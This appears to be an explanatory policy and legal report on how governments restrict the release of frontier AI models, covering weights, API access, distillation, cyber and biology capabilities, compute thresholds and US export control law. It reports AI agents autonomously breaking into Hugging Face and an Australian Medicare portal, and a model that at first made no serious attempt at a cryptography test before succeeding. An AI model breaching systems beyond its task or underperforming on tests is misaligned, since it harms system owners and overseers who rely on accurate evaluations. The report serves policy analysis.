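# Restricting the release of frontier AI models: why governments act, which legal powers they have, and what the US Constitution allows

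## What a frontier model is and how it reaches other people

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A single model can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI tools each did one job. The best-known American families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek build close rivals. The strongest models can find security flaws in widely used software, which helps both those who repair the software and those who attack it. Governments now treat these models as matters of national security, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to cut off access to two Anthropic models already on sale.

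Unlike a crate of missile parts, which a customs officer can hold in one place, an AI model exists in several forms at once: program code, a very large file of numbers, a service running in a data centre, and the answers people get from it. A government that wants to stop a model from spreading has to decide which of these to restrict. Suppose an American company has just finished training a model called Heron, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and officials in Washington do not want a hostile government to have it. Their options depend on which form they try to restrict and how far Heron has already spread.

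### Code, weights, access and outputs

Source code is the human-readable instructions that programmers write. (The computer executes a translated version, object code, which people can hardly read.) Heron's company has code that trained the model and code that runs it. A foreign government that obtained only this code would learn something about the company's methods, but it would not have Heron, because the code contains nothing that Heron learned. The government would still have to gather the data and pay for the training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

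Heron's weights store what it learned. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numerical dials until the model predicts text well, and the weights are the final settings of those dials (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The weights and the architecture, the design that fixes how the numbers combine, together make up the entire working model, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Anyone with Heron's weights, its architecture and enough computing power can therefore run it.

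Most people who use a frontier model do so through an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model over the internet. The company's servers run the model and send back an answer. The user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, a point the Harvard Law Review essay emphasizes. The law may well treat using a model this way differently from possessing it.

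Heron's outputs are its individual answers. Nearly all of them are harmless, but a working attack on a hospital's computers is not. A rule about outputs would leave Heron on sale and require the company to block certain kinds of answer. Developers already try to do this by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by filtering both what users enter and what the models produce. A jailbreak, often just a cleverly worded prompt, gets a model to produce what these safeguards are meant to block. Developers have made their models harder to jailbreak, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

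It makes a large practical difference which of these a rule names. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein drew the distinctions soon after the June order. A control on weights, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, observes, would not touch ordinary API users, since the weights never leave the company's servers. It would touch the company's own foreign engineers who work with them. A control on dangerous outputs would be narrower, but it depends on filters that work. A control on all foreign access is the bluntest of these. Applied to Heron, it would stop an enemy's hackers along with a student in Lyon who wanted help with a spreadsheet, and the government would have to justify it by showing that the filters cannot tell the two apart. (Whether code, weights or outputs count as speech under the First Amendment is a further question, and the answer may differ for each.)

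### Routes that a developer can close

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of model release, from least to most open: fully closed, gradual release, hosted apps, APIs, downloadable models, and fully open models. Each step gives outsiders more access to the model and leaves the developer with less control.

If the company starts by selling API access, it can read the requests that reach Heron (subject to any privacy terms it has agreed to), close the accounts of people who misuse it, tighten the filters overnight, or shut the model off. Researchers call this structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists its advantages as the developer's ability to enforce use policies, monitor use, and revoke access. A developer can sometimes revoke access quickly, as Anthropic did when it shut off both models within hours of receiving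 the June 2026 order. It had to shut them off for everyone, Americans included, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

Switching off an API prevents only future use, though. If Heron wrote an attack program for a user on Monday, closing the user's account on Tuesday does not delete the program.

A more cautious company would use staged access, giving the model first to a small group of chosen partners, watching what happens, and adding users if nothing goes wrong. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, having few users lets the developer update or withdraw every running copy with little disruption and reduces the harm from any flaw it missed. The best-known case is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which began on 7 April. Anthropic gave a model called Claude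 Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could repair their software before models of that strength became common. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company kept access limited because general release would need safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built.

Later versions show that a company can offer different levels of access to the same weights. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Heron's company could likewise keep one set of weights on its servers and offer access through two products.

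People can sometimes get into a model without permission even when its developer restricts access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat reached Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from what it knew of Anthropic's habits. Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed for the article, thought a leak was close to inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. By this account, the group was able to use the model but did not obtain its weights, and a developer can cut off that kind of access once it discovers it.

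### Routes that nobody can close

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another to copy its abilities. A rival uses ordinary API access to send Heron a huge number of questions, saves the replies, and trains its own model on them. The rival never sees or reproduces Heron's weights, but its model gains part of Heron's skill. Heron's company can ban the accounts when it notices, but it cannot take back the answers or shut down the rival's model.

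In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the six, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of exchanges. It says they used APIs, cloud providers and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide the customer's identity and location. It also alleges that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports a statement in which the ministry's spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique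 that American companies use too. The US agencies also describe the technique as legitimate and useful in research, so the two governments' dispute is over what happened and whether these companies had permission.

The weights themselves can also reach other people. Heron's company might send a copy to a foreign subsidiary, or to a cloud provider abroad that will run the model closer to its customers. A contract can require the recipient to guard the file and delete it on request, but the company then relies on the recipient's honesty and security. Someone might also steal the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief could remove Heron's safeguards and run the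 model in secret, and would have no reputation or customers to lose.

Finally, the company may publish the weights, which makes Heron an open-weight model. ("Open source" is a broader term that properly also covers the training code and information about the data, under terms that let anyone use and change the model for any purpose.) Moonshot did this with Kimi K3. It unveiled the model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that on 27 July the company released the weights for developers to download, adapt and deploy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that a release like this lets other companies host the model on their own computers, so it spreads much further than its maker could spread it alone.

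Publishing a model's weights lets a university or a small company build on a model it could never have afforded to train, lets a hospital run one on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and lets many more outsiders examine the model for faults. But publication cannot be undone. Sites that host models can take their copies down, which stops casual users, but anyone determined will find a copy that somebody saved. Users who hold the weights can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new examples) until it no longer refuses requests. Licence terms offer only weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes despite a licence that forbade it. Officials who want to keep Heron's weights out of foreign hands therefore have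 to act before they are published.

Other developers' releases also matter, because restricting Heron does not limit access to an equally capable model that is free to download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research group's running collection of measurements, put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. For cyber capabilities alone, it found a lag of six to seven months in October. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute had estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If those gaps hold, keeping Heron closed would delay public access to a comparable model by roughly half a year. Defenders could repair a good deal of software in that time, though they might not use it well.

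### Who can give the order

In the United States, an official needs a legal power to stop Heron. Congress creates such powers by passing statutes. The most important statute here is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets the executive branch control exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

A statute of this kind is fairly general, so an agency fills in the detail with regulations. These bind companies as long as the regulations stay within what Congress authorised. Under ECRA, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An agency usually makes a regulation by publishing a draft, taking public comments and then issuing a final text, which can take months or years. A new administration can withdraw a regulation made by the previous one. The Biden administration wrote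 a rule that put certain model weights on the export control list, and the Trump administration's BIS rescinded it in May 2025, without Congress passing a law either time.

BIS can also act much faster by sending one company an is-informed letter, which immediately requires it to have a licence for stated transactions. BIS publishes no draft and takes no public comment, and the letter can be confidential. A letter about Heron would bind only the company that received it, so its competitors could go on selling similar models. The letter applies the regulations, so BIS can use it only as far as they and ECRA allow.

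An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct Commerce to test Heron, or to use a power Commerce already holds, but it creates no new power over the company. When an order imposes duties on private companies, the authority comes from somewhere else, nearly always a statute. The Supreme Court applied that principle in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to require developers of the most advanced models to report to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

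A company that objects to any of this can go to court. Judges decide whether the agency stayed within its statute, and whether the statute and the agency's use of it are consistent with the Constitution, which overrides both. A court can therefore find that Congress granted a power over Heron and still forbid the government to use it in a particular way. The part of the Constitution that comes up most in arguments about AI models is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

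Officials who want to restrict Heron's release have three questions to answer. The first is what Heron can do that would justify a restriction, and how anyone knows it can do that. The second is which legal power they can use, given that Congress wrote most of the available statutes with goods and blueprints in mind. The third is what limits apply once the company or one of its customers challenges the order in court.

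## The capabilities that made governments act, and how laws measure them

Government action on frontier models has so far mostly concerned cybersecurity. Cybersecurity concerns prompted the order that cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026. They are also the subject of Executive Order 14409, signed ten days earlier, which invites developers to let officials review the models with the strongest hacking skills before release. Officials also worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) will break into systems on their own, and that AI is speeding up the development of more powerful AI. There is less evidence for these concerns. The biology studies disagree with one another, and the public evidence on the last two consists mainly of a few incidents and a partly redacted assessment.

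### Breaking into software

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. A defender can often repair a program once someone has found the flaw, but an attacker also needs an exploit. It therefore matters whether a new model has gained the ability to find vulnerabilities, to write exploits, or both.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to chosen partners in April 2026, improved most clearly at writing exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared it with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. They had both models try to write working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and Mozilla had since repaired. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got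 part of the way another 29 times. In a second test, the team ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale, where the fifth step means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 got past the second step once, but Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten fully patched programs.

The team had not trained the model specifically for this skill, which came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. A developer therefore can't easily leave it out of a model that programs well. The model also lowers the expertise an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and revealed several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that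 would have let an attacker crash machines remotely.

Outsiders could check only part of this. When Anthropic published, over 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so it withheld the details and posted digital fingerprints of some reports so that it could later prove it had them. Outside contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But no one was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model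 could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had a foothold in their networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would get through good defences.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the public results on Mythos Preview. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) across about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing. Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was better at finding flaws. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms for the maintainers of curl, but curl is heavily audited networking software that several AI tools had already scanned.

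Anthropic reported that the roughly 50 initial partners in its programme, Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when it added about 150 organisations. It is also hard to tell how much of this result is due to the model, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of it. Testers with a large budget can find many flaws even with an ordinary tool, and Epoch AI thinks the extra spending could account for much of the rise.

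Mythos Preview has found weaknesses in the mathematics behind cryptography as well as in code. HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way of proving who sent a message), was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher who didn't specialize in this kind of cryptography worked with the model to find a much better attack in about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 of computing. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would now need keys twice as long for the same security.

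Nobody had put HAWK into use, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Public review of candidates exists to catch such weaknesses, so this counts as a success for defence. If the model had found the same weakness in a scheme that banks were already using, governments would have faced a much more serious problem.

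### Recorded flaws and real attacks

If AI were already making attacks much more common, public records should show it. One part of those records, the number of newly published software flaws, has certainly risen. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security company, had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI, though APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to changes in how organisations report flaws. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's entries, or about 0.5%.

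Attackers use very few of these flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's half-yearly review (Garrity, 2026), compared newly exploited flaws with newly published ones. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and fell to 1.4% by the first half of 2026. Cornelißen gives about the same figure for November. Attackers were no more likely to use flaws that AI had helped to find, having used 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3%. Garrity calls the danger overhyped relative to the evidence so far, but warns that exploitation often comes to light months or years after a flaw is published.

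If attackers keep using 1.4% of published flaws and the number published doubles, they will use twice as many. The actual rise has been smaller. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers found published flaws up 105% over a year and additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws up 37%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. According to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026), the company attributes the rise to attackers getting faster at using flaws that software makers have already disclosed and repaired, and says AI may be helping them.

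Attackers benefit more from speed here because many organisations install repairs late. Matthew Ferren, in Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that finding flaws is often the easy part for defenders. School districts and water plants struggle to keep up with basic repairs. A policy that gives defenders a strong model some months early will help a large software company much more than a water plant, at least until the plant installs the company's repairs.

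### Help for novices in biology

In biology, the fear is that a model could replace the training that most would-be attackers lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Whether models actually give such help depends a good deal on the tasks researchers give the novices.

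The models appear very capable on written questions. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asked specialists and models about practical problems in virology laboratories. The specialists, who could use the internet and answered questions matched to their expertise, averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested people without the relevant expertise on biology problems solvable at a computer. Those with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of four tests.

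In a real laboratory, most of that advantage disappeared. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Of the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate was that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range ran from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help).

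So few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the novices used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier. Still, it is the only one of these studies in which participants did physical lab work, and it gives a government less reason to act than the written tests do. An official might reasonably act on weaker evidence in biology than in cybersecurity, since a single success could kill a great many people. But that argument rests on how bad the outcome would be, and nobody has shown that a novice with a model can cause it.

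### Agents on the loose and faster AI research

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the intrusion as inadvertent and autonomous. Members of Congress from both parties cited it when they proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor.

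The two incidents show that this can happen outside a test, but they are too few to show how often. Limits on release don't solve this problem. Keeping Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, away from foreign users would do nothing about a Heron agent that the company itself uses for an ordinary task. Rules on containing agents would address that more directly, as would a duty to tell the owner of a breached system sooner than three months later.

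AI that speeds up AI research is a different kind of worry because it could leave governments less time to respond to other risks. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement for much of this. Progress on well-specified tasks may also overstate progress on messier ones, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

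Five days later, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It said it based this on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, and the policy allows either basis. A statute could also allow both, though a company would find it much harder to dispute a forecast in court than a measurement.

### What restricting one model changes

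The main objection to the June order was that cutting off one company's models would do little to stop attackers. This is a form of the marginal-risk argument, which holds that the relevant danger of a model is only what it adds to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes identifying the threat, assessing how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope, and then looking for evidence of what the model adds.

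Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter along these lines within days of the order. It had over 40 signatures by the Sunday evening, including those of executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, and two days later it had nearly 150. The signatories wrote that the government had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could reproduce what had alarmed the White House. Stamos understood this to be Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", code which demonstrates that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on such code, and defenders use it to work out what to repair. Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the problem was. Stamos also said that the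 government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

This is a good argument for Fable 5 but a weaker one for Mythos 5, although the letter asked the government to lift the restrictions on both. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into complete attacks that ran without human help, and that Fable could not search the whole Linux kernel for security bugs. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that Zack Korman, co-founder of a security start-up, thought the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer, another security specialist, opposed the order but criticised some signatories for playing down abilities that they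 had earlier described as a threat.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to the unequal treatment. It argued that Mythos had at most a modest and shrinking lead, and that the government had left models with similar hacking abilities under a voluntary system. The second point shows that the policy was inconsistent, but a government could fix that either by restricting all the models or by restricting none. EFF accepts that real cyber risks may justify limited rules if they are even-handed and no more burdensome than necessary.

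Some evidence counts against the claim that rivals were just as good. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of the trend, compared with seven for Mythos Preview. It attributed the impression that they were equal partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. However, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies.

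Chinese open-weight models make the objection stronger. The estimates in the previous section put open-weight models, including Chinese ones, roughly four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that denial cannot keep the United States ahead and drives customers elsewhere. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised access that no border could interrupt. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, where Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures measure the models' popularity with OpenRouter's customers, who care about price, and not whether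 the models can attack a network as well as Mythos can.

If a restriction gains only a few months, it matters a lot whether defenders can use the model during that time. Project Glasswing gave them access and the June order removed it for them as well as for others, so people who supported Glasswing could consistently oppose the order. In October, Anthropic extended its approach to three tiers of access for security professionals who pass its checks, with fewer blocks on how they can use the models.

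A weakness of the marginal-risk argument is that its conclusion depends on which older models a release is compared with. Each new model may add little risk to the one before it, so a company that compares every release with the previous month's best model can justify all of them, even if the last is far more dangerous than the first. Comparing each release with what was available a year earlier is more cautious, but it may lead officials to restrict capabilities that any attacker can already get from a downloadable model.

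### Counting operations

A law that restricts dangerous models needs a way to identify them. The easiest thing to measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so falls under its rules for models with systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

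A company can estimate the number of operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token of training text. If Heron has 400 billion weights and learns from 15 trillion tokens, its training takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. An inspector can check the figure against records of the computers used. A university that trains a small model can use the same calculation to establish that the law does not apply to it.

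Compute is only a proxy for capability. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Executive Order 14110's general compute threshold would miss these models if the order were still in force. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high, so an official who relied on them might have thought that the threshold covered the models. His statement is a weaker objection to the EU's threshold, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can still exceed 10^25.

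*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) also estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the end of 2023 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after that, which is below the European threshold. A regulator can keep lowering the threshold to cover models with a particular dangerous capability, but it will then also cover more and more harmless models that are good at other things.

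Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model after training. AISI allowed the models up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its network simulation and found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. An attacker can therefore get more out of a model by spending more to run it, without changing the training compute that the law measures. Distillation causes a similar problem, because the copy can cost much less to train than the original.

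### Testing what a model can do

The alternative is to measure the dangerous ability itself. Executive Order 14409 does this for hacking, using a classified benchmark. A capability test could identify Heron as dangerous despite its modest training compute, and exempt a larger model that cannot hack. But nobody can test Heron properly until its training is finished, and by then its weights could be stolen.

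Testers can also miss an ability that a model has. When Anthropic's researchers set Mythos Preview to look for attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind, the model at first made no serious attempt at the problem and wrote that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher sent a few short, badly typed messages pushing it to look for something new. Within days it had found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, though the attack works only on the weakened version and has no practical use. The researchers would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after the first runs. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one, because the testers may have given up too early.

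Test results can also go out of date quickly. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested never completed the institute's other simulation, an attack on industrial equipment. In later tests, a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network simulation in 6 of 10, up from 3. Anthropic had not announced a new model in between, so a law that requires one test before release would have relied on the earlier scores. AISI expects that simulations without defenders will soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, and is building simulations with active defenders. Models have also improved faster than the institute predicted. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double from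 eight months to 4.7.

Another difficulty is deciding what to test. Vinh Nguyen, in the other Council on Foreign Relations essay, argues that a model that looks unremarkable by itself may become a powerful hacking tool when somebody connects it to other software and real networks. Nguyen would therefore have the government assess whole systems. Such tests would better reflect how people use models, but they would take far more work, because the same model can be used in thousands of products. Officials would have to define which systems need review broadly enough to include the dangerous ones, but narrowly enough that the few people qualified to test them can keep up.

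Even a perfect test of a model's hacking skill could not show whether people will use it for attack or defense. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who signed the open letter, argues that defenders need a model to repair the bugs in a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm that it works (quoted in Duque, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*). A model that does this well will tend to score highly on a test meant to find dangerous models. Officials can use the score to identify which models deserve attention, but they still have to decide who may use them and for what.

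A law can combine the two methods, using compute to choose which models to test and the test results to decide what to do about them. This saves testers' time, but models below the compute threshold are never tested. Heron, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would fall below a threshold of 10^26. Officials would then need some other way to learn what it can do, and Nguyen points out that only the companies that build frontier models can see their capabilities before release.

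## How US export control law applies to AI models

Officials who want to keep Heron, the hypothetical model from the earlier sections, away from foreign users would probably look first at export control law, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. A lawyer applying the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to Heron must answer several questions in order. Do the regulations cover Heron? Has BIS put it on the control list, or does a rule about particular users or uses apply to it? Does what the company plans to do count as an export? Does an exclusion apply? Whether the company needs a licence, and whether BIS would grant one, matters only after those questions are settled.

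Much of the difficulty in applying export controls to AI is deciding what counts as the export. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that export control powers developed around separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. A model that answers anyone, anywhere, at any time does not fit that pattern well. The export might be the weights, the act of running the model, or the ability the customer gains from it.

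### What the regulations cover

BIS's *Part 734* applies the EAR to every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, apart from some listed exclusions. An item can be a physical product, software or technology. Most of these items can be exported without a licence. For example, a toaster in an Ohio warehouse is "subject to the EAR", but its maker does not need a licence to ship it to Norway.

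Heron's source code is software, but its weights are harder to classify. ECRA defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and the EAR does not cover information that does not meet the definition of technology. A turbine blueprint meets the definition because an engineer needs it to build the turbine, but Heron's weights are not instructions for building something else. Officials could argue that people need the weights to use Heron's software, or that the weights are software themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the June order, notes that the EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models". But the word has been there since at least 1996, so whoever wrote it did not have anything like Heron in mind.

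BIS keeps a list of items it controls for specific reasons, and each entry has a number called an ECCN. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. If an item is subject to the EAR but not on the list, exporters call it EAR99, and they can usually send it abroad without a licence unless the destination is under embargo or the recipient or intended use is restricted. The list has an entry for software specially designed to produce or deliver hacking tools, but Heron would be hard to classify under it, because most of Heron's customers use it for ordinary office work.

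Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on the reason for the control and the destination. BIS also announces how it will treat applications, which can matter as much as the listing. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for selling Nvidia's H200 chips and their equivalents to China, but replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, giving sellers a real chance of approval.

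### The short life of ECCN 4E091

For a while the list did have an entry for model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also added ECCN 4E091, a control on model weights. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not have applied to Heron.

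The rule also had a provision for weights produced abroad. This type of provision, called a foreign direct product rule, lets BIS control a foreign-made item because of the American technology used to make it. Faegre Drinker also describes a new warning to American cloud providers about foreign companies that have a US subsidiary order the training of an advanced model and then collect the weights.

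BIS left out open-weight models. The EAR already exclude published software and technology, so BIS would have had to rewrite that exclusion to control weights that were free to download. BIS also judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks. This made some sense while the best open-weight models were well behind the closed ones. But it also meant that a company could publish its weights for anyone to download without the licence it would need to send them privately to a foreign partner.

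Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS still had to publish a notice in the Federal Register to remove the text from the regulations, and it did not do so for another eighteen months. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May 2026, still refers to a "non-enforcement policy" for parts of the rule. Many accounts, including the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, nevertheless treat the May 2025 announcement as the end of the rule.

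A new rule about chips formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No entry on the control list has named model weights since. When Commerce acted against Anthropic earlier that year, in June, the entry was still on the list, but nobody was enforcing it. Commerce might have tried to revive it, but a control on weights would not have covered customers who only sent questions to the models.

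### Acting without a list entry

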